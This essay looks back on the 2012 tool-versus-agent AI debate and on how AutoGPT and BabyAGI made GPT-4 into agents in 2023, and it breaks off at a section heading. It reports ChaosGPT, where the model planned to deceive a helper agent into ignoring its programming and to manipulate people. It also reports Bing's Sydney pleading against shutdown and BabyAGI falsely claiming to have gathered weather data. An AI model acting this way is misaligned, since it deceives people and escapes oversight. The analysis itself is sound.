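# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the claim that AI tools become agents

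## What the claim that tools become agents says, and what it predicted

In spring 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4, hobbyists published programs that called the model repeatedly so that it set its own tasks and acted on them. The best known were AutoGPT and BabyAGI. For a decade, people had argued about whether AI would stay a tool that answers questions or become an agent that acts, and they saw these programs as a test of their predictions.

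A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer messages. It replies to each message, then does nothing until the next one arrives. As a chat model, GPT-4 was a Tool AI, meaning that it answered or recommended and left every action to a person.

To get actions out of such a model, a programmer writes a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds the model prompts, stores its results and carries out the actions it names. Osmani's tutorial *Lesson 3* describes the steps. The programmer sends the model the user's request and a list of available functions, such as one that searches the web and one that saves a file. The model returns text that names a function and the inputs for it. The programmer's code, not the model, runs the function and sends back the result. The model then either writes its answer or names another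 function.

In an agent loop, this repeats without a person in between. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. If the goal is a report comparing three bicycles, the model's first output might be a web search, its second a request to open one of the pages, and its tenth a command to save the finished text. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, which *AI agents that use tools* (Varoquaux, 2025) identifies as the difference from traditional programming. The context window limits how much the model can take into account in one call, so on a long job the scaffold also has to select which earlier results to show it.

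An Agent AI chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. The same model can be part of a tool or an agent, depending on the code around it.

### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky drew the same dividing line eleven years before GPT-4. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking it to look at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that expected machines to overtake human intelligence and hoped to design one with safe goals. On 11 May 2012, he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) to the discussion site LessWrong to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed a powerful AI would be an agent.

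Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky generalised from this that a tool works in two steps. It calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. He reasoned that programmers can nearly always separate calculation from execution, so they can leave execution out. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, answered aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

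Karnofsky thought a tool with general, superhuman ability would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful, perhaps enough to help people work out how to build a safe agent. In forecasting how general AI would work, he also argued that a tool "ought to be our default picture", because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did.

Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that its makers could let it skip particular human reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This answer is a weak point in his forecast, because it fairly describes people gradually turning a tool into an agent.

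Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed how hard the last step, from tool to agent, would be in a long email exchange. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, supported the institute. Karnofsky sketched his tool as a few lines of code that go through the possible actions, predict the outcome of each, score it against the user's wishes, and report the best one. Tallinn called such a system inherently unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere, and then sends them.

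When Tallinn asked whether adding such a main loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He pointed out that a program that can only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded human. He was more confident that people would hold back. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, he said, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and in general people let software control something only once they are very confident that it is safe. Tallinn was unpersuaded. He wrote that if several groups each had such a machine, each would be under pressure to cut the time its machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably win outright.

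The hobbyists of 2023 wrote something close to Tallinn's main loop. They replaced the formal quantity to be maximised with a goal in plain English and used GPT-4 to generate the next action.

### Why a tool might not stay one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied on its behalf in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that displaying a plan is less harmless than it sounds. A planner good enough to be worth having will give answers that nobody can check, for instance that a certain DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer. If its makers then demand answers that people understand, the software has to model its readers and choose explanations by their effect on them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the machine replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits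 suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky's other objection was more mundane but bears more directly on 2023. He argued that Karnofsky had generalised from software that advises people, when most software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that advises people is simply more visible to them. In other software, Yudkowsky wrote, getting human advice usually takes too much time or money, or adds too little.

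A systems administrator made much the same point from experience in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Once a script reliably answers a question, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible, so the path from question-answerer to tool to agent is "a natural progression just in process automation". The administrator added that it took long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without the agents making a mess, and that they still produced surprises.

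In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong thread that reposted this part of the essay for separate discussion, readers debated whether people would build agents even if they were dangerous. One was certain that humans will build them as soon as they can. Another objected that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such bombs require massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent, once computers are powerful enough, should require only the knowledge of how to make one.

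Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. His *Tools want to become agents* starts with a tool whose task is to find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and those resources include the AI itself, which is clever, fast and possibly able to improve itself. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan looks. The conversion need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or it could come from an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

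The argument depends on the range of plans the tool searches. Google Maps searches only road routes, so none of the plans it considers would turn it into an agent. Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that an instruction to make a million paperclips "and stop" leaves no room for an agent that carries on forever. The reply in the thread was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits how long the tool runs, but not what the plan contains. That seems right for a planner that can consider any kind of plan. But the thread also includes an admission that the argument is certain only in a toy setting, and that how far it applies to real systems still had to be worked out.

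### Gwern's two arguments

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the fullest case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues that buyers and competitors will choose agents over tools, and that agents learn better. Despite the title, neither argument requires a tool to want anything.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As some parts of a process get faster, the slowest remaining part increasingly limits the overall speed. If a human takes up a share *h* of the total time and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which stays below 1/*h* however large *s* becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so speeding up the AI can never make the system more than twice as fast.

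To see what this does to incentives, suppose an AI and its human reviewer each take 60 seconds over a decision.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time with the reviewer | Time without the reviewer | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 66 seconds | 6 seconds | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 101 times faster |

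With the reviewer in place, a hundredfold improvement in the AI doesn't quite double the output, while the gain from removing the reviewer grows in proportion to the AI's improvement. Gwern therefore expects people to accept an agent that is worse than the human in many respects, as long as it is sufficiently faster or cheaper.

The human does not necessarily keep the quality up, either. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the machine's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. A tool's output is also only a substitute for what people want. A driver who uses directions, for example, wants to be at the destination.

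Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but argues that on economic grounds alone, agents will "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse".

That clause matters a lot because the arithmetic above counts only time. If the agent that needs 6 seconds per decision errs half the time, and each error takes an hour to repair, then each decision takes about half an hour on average, compared with 66 seconds for the AI with a reviewer who catches every error. So the economic argument has very little force unless the AI is already nearly good enough to be left alone.

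The other argument is that agents won't be worse than tools. Gwern's short version treats agents as a superset of tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer, so it should match a tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern says even this requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring.

The long version is that a system learns more efficiently when it chooses what to look at, what to compute and what to try next. Suppose a line has a hidden boundary, and a learner can ask which side of it a given point is on. Locating the boundary to within 1% of the line's length takes on the order of 100 questions if the points are random, but only seven if the learner picks each point to halve the remaining interval. In general, the number of questions falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of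 log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error.

Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms select which parts of an input to concentrate on. Other designs vary how long to compute before answering. During training, a system can pick its own examples or learning rate, and search programs can design the network itself. The outermost level is action in the world. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength through self-play. Prediction alone can fail for a robot arm, because a collection of random movements will probably contain no successful grip to learn from. A system that tries its best guess and adjusts can still learn to grip.

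This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. Gwern calls it a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Gwern also acknowledges that it is harder to implement and can require much more computation. The prediction is that, in the long run, agents trained this way will be more capable and more useful than tools.

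Much of this evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Gwern draws from it. A network that chooses which words of a question to attend to is making choices in Gwern's sense, yet by Karnofsky's definition it remains a tool as long as it only displays its answer. AlphaGo could print its preferred move and let a person place the stone. The examples make a good case that choosing improves learning, but Gwern has to rely on the economic argument for the claim that the finished product must act unsupervised.

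Gwern wrote about agents trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the hobbyists of 2023 trained nothing. They put prompts in a loop around an OpenAI model without changing its internal settings. The outcome of one action could change the next prompt, but it couldn't make the model better at acting. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on GPT-4, but the reward came from people's ratings of its answers, not from the results of long chains of actions. The programs could therefore roughly test the economic argument, but hardly the one about learning. Testing that had to wait until developers trained models to act.

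### Four claims and what they predicted for GPT-4

"Tools become agents" has stood for at least four different claims, and these writers don't all hold the same ones.

The attempt claim is that people will try to turn capable tools into agents, soon and without being asked. Tallinn held this view, and so does Gwern, who thinks some people will inevitably choose agents because preferences differ. Yudkowsky's list of software that never asks permission also supports the claim. It predicted that volunteers would build their own agents within weeks or months of getting GPT-4, with no company or government behind them. Karnofsky had expected people to hold back until they were confident of safety, but he had in mind a machine that could design superweapons. A hobbyist could connect GPT-4 to a web browser, honestly believing that nothing terrible would happen. Many early attempts would be evidence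 against Karnofsky's view of what tempts people, but they wouldn't show how people would treat a machine they feared.

The ease claim is that turning a capable tool into a useful agent takes little extra work. Tallinn stated it most plainly when he called the master program "trivial", and several LessWrong readers agreed with him. Karnofsky partly agreed. The systems administrator's many errors suggest that getting a loop to run is different from getting it to do the job, a distinction the 2011 emails don't make clearly. Gwern is often cited for the ease claim but never makes it, and says outright that agents are harder to build. For GPT-4, the claim predicted that a short program would be enough and that the resulting agents would finish real work almost immediately, so it was the claim most open to quick refutation.

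The advantage claim is Gwern's main thesis: agents will outperform tools and so displace them. Its chief opponent, K. Eric Drexler, rejects picturing advanced AI as the mind of a single goal-directed agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and describes a broad range of AI services instead. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the idea with a superintelligent Google Translate, which would handle multilingual puns better than any human but do nothing except translate. In Gwern's summary, Drexler grants that agency has benefits but still expects narrow tools to win economically. Applied to GPT-4, the advantage claim predicted that users would move from chatting to delegating wherever their own reading and approving had become the slow part. It set no date, and the escape clause covers any period in which agents are still considerably worse. The claim is therefore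 compatible with bad agents in April 2023, but not with agents that stay bad for years as models improve.

The last claim, the drive claim, is that a capable enough tool will plan or act like an agent even if nobody converts it into one. Armstrong's argument is one version. Another comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes at length. Bostrom argues that software that searches hard enough for a way to meet its criterion may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. Karnofsky denied that a tool would have any such tendency. Gwern had thought the worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, turned out to imitate agents well after being trained only to predict text. Bostrom expects such plans only above some high level of ability and doesn't say where that level is, so the drive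 claim predicted nothing definite about GPT-4. Looking for the effect would have required examining the plans the chat model offered when nobody had converted it into an agent. AutoGPT and BabyAGI couldn't provide that evidence because people had converted the model in both cases.

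## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI turned a chat model into an agent

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately. A scaffold, however, needs the API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. According to *OpenAI Debuts GPT-4 Multi-Modal Generative AI Model With a Sense of Humor* (2023), developers had to join a waitlist for API access. They would then pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word.

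On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call other companies' services while answering a message. This gave the model a way to act, but a person still had to start each exchange.

Yohei Nakajima went further on 28 March, when he posted on Twitter about a "task-driven autonomous agent", the forerunner of BabyAGI. On 30 March, sixteen days after GPT-4's release, Toran Bruce Richards uploaded AutoGPT, then spelled Auto-GPT, to the code-sharing site GitHub. By 5 April somebody had used it to run ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, more than the programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had 12,000, according to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click, so many of the people who starred these programs may never have run them.

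Running AutoGPT meant installing several other programs and typing commands into a terminal, but web versions soon appeared. About a month after AutoGPT's release, New Atlas' *The insane promise* recommended AgentGPT, which ran in a browser, to readers who wanted to skip the installation.

### Two projects that people mixed up

Neither Nakajima nor Richards worked at an AI laboratory. Richards lived in Edinburgh and had founded Significant Gravitas, a company that applied video game techniques to other kinds of software, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*. Nakajima was a partner at Untapped Capital, a Seattle venture capital firm, and told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub. He was surprised that other developers started running his code.

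Both projects began with the idea of an automatic entrepreneur. Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" to come up with business ideas and draft marketing, a trend known as HustleGPT, and he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend who saw the prototype called it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, and Nakajima only then concluded that it would work better as an agent for tasks in general. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the documentation for AutoGPT, calls Richards the creator of "Entrepreneur-GPT". AutoGPT's setup screen, copied out by the programmer Corin in *Auto-GPT* (2023), suggested as a sample role an AI that runs businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth".

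Early commentary often confused the two. Kahn used "AutoGPT" for a whole category of programs, described BabyAGI as one version of it, and wrote that such programs combined GPT-4 with LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, and Pinecone, a database. The newsletter TheTechOasis listed the same three components for AutoGPT. But Pinecone was part of Nakajima's design, whereas AutoGPT's April documentation lists it as one of five options for storing the program's memory, with a local file as the default. LangChain's developers wrote their own versions of both programs, which probably added to the confusion.

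Confusing BabyAGI with AutoGPT matters because they work differently. BabyAGI manages a to-do list, and its first version could only write text. AutoGPT has no such list and chooses one command at a time, and these commands have effects outside the model.

### BabyAGI's loop

Nakajima's published script was 140 lines, including 105 lines of code. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* rebuilds it with the toolkit's components and prints every prompt, so the mechanism is easy to follow.

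In Nakajima's BabyAGI, the user supplies an objective and a first task, such as "Make a todo list". On each pass, the program takes the first task off the list and calls the model three times. In the execution call, the model gets the objective and the task and writes a response. In the task-creation call, it gets that response and the remaining tasks, and writes new tasks that don't overlap with those remaining. In the prioritisation call, it gets the combined list and reorders it by priority. The code labels each call an "agent", but all three go to a language model and differ only in their prompts.

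As pseudocode, with MODEL standing for one call to the language model:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat forever:
    task    = remove the first item from tasks
    context = names of up to 5 finished tasks, looked up by objective
    result  = MODEL("do this task", objective, context, task)
    save result in the store, labelled with the name of the task
    new     = MODEL("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
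    tasks   = MODEL("reorder, remove nothing", objective, tasks + new)
```

The store is a vector database, which converts each saved text into a list of numbers (1,536 of them in LangChain's version) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search returns the entries closest to the query. This lets a scaffold keep far more text than fits in the context window and pick out the few relevant pieces for the next prompt.

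BabyAGI saves the full result of each task, but its lookup returns only the names of finished tasks. The blogger techy8855 points out the same behavior in an annotation of Nakajima's own code. When the model carries out the seventh task, its prompt may therefore contain the title of the second task but not the result. A finding can reach later steps only if the model includes it in the name of a new task during the task-creation call. The lookup also always searches by the objective rather than the current task, so once more than five tasks are finished, it doesn't favor the ones that the current task depends on.

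There is also no rule for stopping. None of the three prompts includes a check for whether the objective has been met. The task-creation prompt calls for more tasks every time, and the prioritisation prompt forbids removing any. LangChain added an optional limit on the number of passes, with a comment in the code that the program "will keep on going forever" without one.

*How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities*, by the software company SEP, includes a log that shows BabyAGI's to-do list drifting away from a small job. SEP gave BabyAGI the objective of writing a short summary history of neural nets. The first list had seven items, ending with editing the summary. Several passes later, the list had nineteen items, including the potential of neural nets in climate modelling and the ethics of autonomous weapons, but it no longer included writing the summary.

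LangChain's example had the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The first pass produced a to-do list. On the second, the task was to gather the expected temperature range, and the model's output was that it had gathered the data and the range was 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It had gathered nothing, because this version of the program had no connection to the internet or any weather service. On the third pass, the task was to check current conditions, and the model gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees. The third prompt didn't include the second result, so the contradiction is unsurprising. The run stopped there because LangChain had limited it to three passes. By then the program had added several more tasks but had not written the report.

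LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as a program that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Kahn reported that Nakajima's original version didn't carry out its responses, and that other developers, including LangChain's, built versions that could act on the internet. A later LangChain guide, *BabyAGI*, first shows the program without tools and explains that it makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results.

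The original BabyAGI, then, was still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Nakajima had automated the user's part of the conversation, which was reading an answer and thinking of what to ask next. That took him about a hundred lines of code, which supports Tallinn's remark that the master program would be trivial, at least for getting a loop to run.

### AutoGPT's cycle

An AutoGPT user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT inserts these into a long system message, the instructions sent to the model at the start of every call. Weng (2023), a survey of agents built on language models, reproduces the version in use around June 2023. Under these instructions, the model must make decisions without seeking help from the user, prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications", and save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words.

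The message then lists twenty commands and the inputs each one needs. The model can search Google, ask a question about a web page, read, write and delete files, copy a code repository, run a Python program, generate an image or send a tweet. It can also start other agents and exchange messages with them. These agents run on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper and weaker model. AutoGPT also has a command for doing nothing and, unlike BabyAGI, one for declaring the job complete and shutting down.

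Each reply must follow a fixed layout in JSON, a format with labelled fields that ordinary code can read. The first group of fields is for the model's reasoning:

- "text", the current thought
- "reasoning", the grounds for it
- "plan", a short list of steps
- "criticism", a comment on the model's own work
- "speak", a summary for the user

The other group holds the name of one command and its inputs. The scaffold reads the command from these fields and continues the agent loop. If the model leaves out a bracket or breaks a line in the wrong place, the scaffold may be unable to read any of the reply. Weng observed that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with this problem.

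The thoughts in each reply can affect the command that follows, because a language model writes in order and its plan is already part of the text it is continuing when it reaches the command. Researchers had already tested this idea in ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. The method worked better with the thoughts than without them. AutoGPT's demand for self-criticism resembles Reflexion, in which the model writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and is given those notes on the next try. Its helper agents resemble HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT splits a request into tasks and assigns each one to a specialised model. HuggingGPT appeared only at the end of March 2023, so it is more likely that several people had the same idea at about the same time than that Richards borrowed it.

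AutoGPT's memory has three layers. The most recent exchanges stay in the prompt word for word. Older ones go into a store, and the scaffold retrieves entries that seem relevant to the current step. The model can also write notes to files, though they help only if it later issues the command to read them.

LangChain's *AutoGPT* shows a run of LangChain's version of the program on 18 April 2023, with the complete prompt printed at every step. The goal was again a weather report for San Francisco, but this time the model could search. It first searched for the current weather, and the result was 54°F and sunny. The second prompt contained that exchange twice, once as recent conversation and once under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". The model then wrote a report to a file and marked the job as finished in its third reply. The third prompt went out 27 seconds after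 the first.

Unlike BabyAGI's run, this one used real data, carried a result over to the next step, and finished. Even so, the report gave a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, none of which was in the search result. The scaffold confirmed that the file had been saved but could not check its contents. Both of LangChain's examples used the toolkit's default models, which were then from the GPT-3.5 family, so the invented figures are weak evidence about GPT-4.

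### Twelve replies about the weather

A longer log from the original program appears in *AutoGPT*, by Weights & Biases, which makes software for recording machine-learning experiments. The agent, named Weather-Master, had four goals: find the current weather in Dublin, find it in San Francisco, calculate the difference, and shut down. Its first eight replies went as follows.

| Reply | Command that the model named | What the scaffold returned |
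|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for the current weather in Dublin | eight search results |
| 2 | look up the answer on AccuWeather's Dublin page | mostly cloudy, 12°C |
| 3 | search for the current weather in San Francisco | eight search results |
| 4 | look up the answer on AccuWeather's San Francisco page | cloudy, 9°C |
| 5 | evaluate code that subtracts one temperature from the other | advice to use more descriptive variable names and add comments |
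| 6 | evaluate the same code with longer variable names | the same advice |
| 7 | evaluate the same code with comments added | an error, because the scaffold couldn't read the reply |
| 8 | evaluate the same code, reformatted | advice to add comments, use functions and choose better names |

The first four replies are a fair example of how an agent loop should work. The model chose to use AccuWeather and to look up the cities one after the other without being told to. It based each step on the previous result and had both temperatures by the fourth reply.

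The trouble came from the name of AutoGPT's "Evaluate Code" command. The command sent code for review and returned suggestions for improvement, but many programmers would take its name to mean running the code. After each batch of suggestions, the model revised the code and submitted it again. To run the subtraction, it would have had to write the code to a file and then use a different command, "Execute Python File". It could also have skipped the code and written that the difference was three degrees.

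After the ninth reply, the user typed that the code looked fine and that the program should run it. The tenth reply began with a statement that the model would now run the code, but then named the same review command. The user typed "run the code" after the eleventh reply. The twelfth also included a statement that the model would run the code, but the command was again for a review. The self-criticism field read "None" in all twelve replies.

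The system message that Weng reproduced a few weeks later includes a command named "Analyze Code" that takes the same input. If this was a renaming, it was sensible, because the model had only the names in the list and the results that came back to work from. A poorly chosen word in the scaffold could derail a nearly finished job. Reviewers in April and May reported many other runs that got stuck in loops.

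### The approval prompt and continuous mode

Weather-Master's user could step in because AutoGPT normally displayed the model's thoughts and proposed action before every command, then waited for input. According to Significant Gravitas, typing "y" approved that command, "y -10" approved the next ten, "n" quit the program, and any other text went to the model as feedback.

In this mode AutoGPT was close to being a tool. The model proposed an action and gave its reasons, and the code carried it out only if a person approved. The prompt nevertheless described an independent agent, with standing instructions that included "No user assistance".

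Users could turn off the pause for approval by adding `--continuous` to the command that started AutoGPT. The program then ran until the model marked the job complete or somebody stopped it from the keyboard. Significant Gravitas advised against this, warning that the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The documentation also recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, for tasks that needed high security.

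The difference between Tool AI and Agent AI thus came down to one command-line option. Karnofsky had pictured people dropping particular human reviews as experience justified it. AutoGPT's users could drop all of them within a week of its release, when nobody had much experience of what the steps would do. A milder option was to approve ten commands at once, which also saved time. In the LangChain run, successive prompts went out 11 and 16 seconds apart. At that speed, a person who has to read five fields of text and press a key at every step soon becomes the slow part of the process, which is the situation in Gwern's economic argument.

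### What a run cost

Running an agent unattended could also be expensive. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold had to resend the system message, the list of commands and the recent history with each call, and OpenAI charged for all of it. At launch, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. The standard version could handle about 8,000 tokens per call, prompt and output combined.

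Suppose that a step fills that space, with 80% of it prompt and 20% reply:

- Prompt: 6,400 tokens at 3 cents per 1,000 = 19.2 cents
- Reply: 1,600 tokens at 6 cents per 1,000 = 9.6 cents
- One step: 28.8 cents
- Fifty steps: $14.40

New Atlas gave the same total for a 50-step plan, which is close to the most that 50 calls to the standard model could cost with this split. A 1,600-token reply would be about 1,200 words, much longer than the replies in the published logs. A step with a 3,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply would have cost about 10 cents, or about $5 for 50 steps.

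The New Atlas reviewer paid even less. An agent that collected campfire songs made 94 requests before the reviewer stopped it, and they cost about 45 cents in total. The reviewer attributed the low cost to the small size of the requests, but size alone can't explain it. Half a cent per request would have bought only about 160 tokens of GPT-4 prompt, and AutoGPT's system message alone is several times longer. GPT-3.5 cost a fifth of a cent per 1,000 tokens, so half a cent would have bought roughly 2,400 tokens, a plausible size for one step. Most of the requests therefore probably went to GPT-3.5. AutoGPT used GPT-3.5 to summarise documents, and it had a mode that used only that model, for people still waiting for access to GPT-4. Some of the output that people attributed to GPT-4 in April 2023 may well have come from GPT-3.5.

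Even the higher figures are modest next to a professional's hourly rate if the program finishes the job, but one that never finished could keep running up charges. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these agents was accidentally running up a large bill, though he could easily imagine versions that would be hard to control.

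### ChaosGPT

A video posted on 5 April showed a user running AutoGPT in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT. According to The Quint, the program had five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. The warning about continuous mode appeared on the screen, but the user went ahead.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes how the program pursued that goal. The model first planned to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. The program ran a Google search and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model proposed tweeting about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to do more research. The helper replied that it was focused on peace, so the main model planned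 to deceive it and have it ignore its programming. When that failed, the program went back to searching Google.

At some point the model wrote that it needed power and proposed to gain it by manipulating people on Twitter. The Decoder noted with some amusement that it planned to do so within the law. This was probably because AutoGPT's system message included a standard instruction for every agent to avoid legal complications, which the user who typed in the five goals had apparently left in place.

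When Vice published its report, the practical result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One called for eliminating human beings before they could do more harm to the planet.

ChaosGPT is no evidence for the drive claim, because the model didn't come up with any of its goals. It is relevant to the attempt claim and to Karnofsky's expectation that people would hold back. Three weeks after GPT-4's release, someone had given the model the worst goals they could think of and switched off the approval step. They may have been confident, though, that a program that could do little more than search and tweet would fail.

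## April 2023: the case that the prediction had come true

On 8 April 2023, three days after the ChaosGPT video, Ben West posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. West asked whether anyone could now judge the predictions from 2012, and contrasted Karnofsky's view that general AI should be pictured as a tool by default with the replies from Yudkowsky and Gwern.

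West asked partly because people on Twitter had been arguing that nobody should trust Yudkowsky because of his bad past predictions. West also wanted to know whether keeping AI tool-like was a promising way to make it safe.

The post didn't mention AutoGPT or BabyAGI. Some people who replied judged the language models themselves, and others judged what people were doing with the models or where the industry was heading. That explains a good deal of their disagreement.

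The most confident answer came on 10 April from Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. He thought it "pretty clear" that AI development was on course for the kind of agents that the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worried about eleven years earlier. If people wanted a world of AI tools, they would have to coordinate to get it. Kokotajlo also stated in advance what would count as a mistake. He would consider himself "very wrong and very surprised" if all of the following were true in five more years:

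- The most advanced systems are still basically autocomplete.
- They can't take a long series of actions, with new input after each one, while humans stay out of the loop.
- They can't learn online, meaning while they are in use.
- None of this is because people coordinated to slow down progress towards agents.

The five years end in April 2028, but Kokotajlo will almost certainly not have to concede. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, tests models on software engineering and research tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't complete. Models now take long series of actions without a person, so the second item on the list is false, and one false item is enough to spare him from conceding. The item about learning is harder to judge. An agent can save notes and read them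 later, as AutoGPT could, but the notes don't change the model.

Kokotajlo had set himself a lenient test, though, because he would also have passed it if agents had worked but most people still preferred tools. The result supports his claim about where development was heading, but it doesn't settle Gwern's claim that agents will displace tools.

### Were the models agentic at all?

JP Addison, who had answered West a day before Kokotajlo did, thought both sides were fairly wrong. A single AI system was useful for far more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet the systems were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected so much general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky's essay, Addison gave it somewhat more credit, because Karnofsky had argued fairly narrowly that AI need not be an agent, and that seemed to describe the world of April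 2023. Addison still expected agents to arrive eventually.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with the description of the models. Habryka pointed out that the models predict what humans would write, and that humans are pretty agentic. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to persuade many people who talked with it not to shut it down.

Addison replied that the models were more agentic than a rock, but less agentic than one would expect of an AI that can pass the law school entrance exam. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and, as Addison understood it, had to "coax and prod" the model into steps that even a rudimentary agent should have taken.

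The two used "agentic" to describe how persistently a model pursues something when left to itself. Karnofsky's distinction was whether the software executes an action or only displays it. By his definition Sydney was a tool, however much it pleaded, because a person had to read each message and decide what to do. Sydney's pleas are some evidence for the drive claim, since nobody had converted the chatbot into an agent. But the evidence is weak, because a model trained on human writing has seen many characters beg for their lives and can reproduce the begging without planning to survive.

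In the forum's thread, only the user RobertM drew on the new programs directly, and only in a footnote. RobertM argued on 9 April that the distinction between tools and agents hardly matters for safety. On this argument, an AI that makes better plans than humans for changing the world is dangerous whether or not its makers connect it to anything, because its answers already steer events towards a narrow target. RobertM added in the footnote that even if the laboratory doesn't connect it, the internet had shown that people "will do it themselves, and quickly, too".

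In the same comment, however, RobertM was unsure how to evaluate the predictions and called the distinction basically confused.

West's question also appeared on LessWrong, where a commenter gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing something like the generative AI boom so early, but thought Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out in the end". The commenter's reason was that people were turning generative AI into agents as fast as they could, "since there's a ton of economic value there".

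Karnofsky may no longer have been defending the opposing view. Another commenter, Buck, noted on the Effective Altruism Forum that Karnofsky's beliefs on the subject had changed a lot since 2012.

### A plan that needed everyone to cooperate

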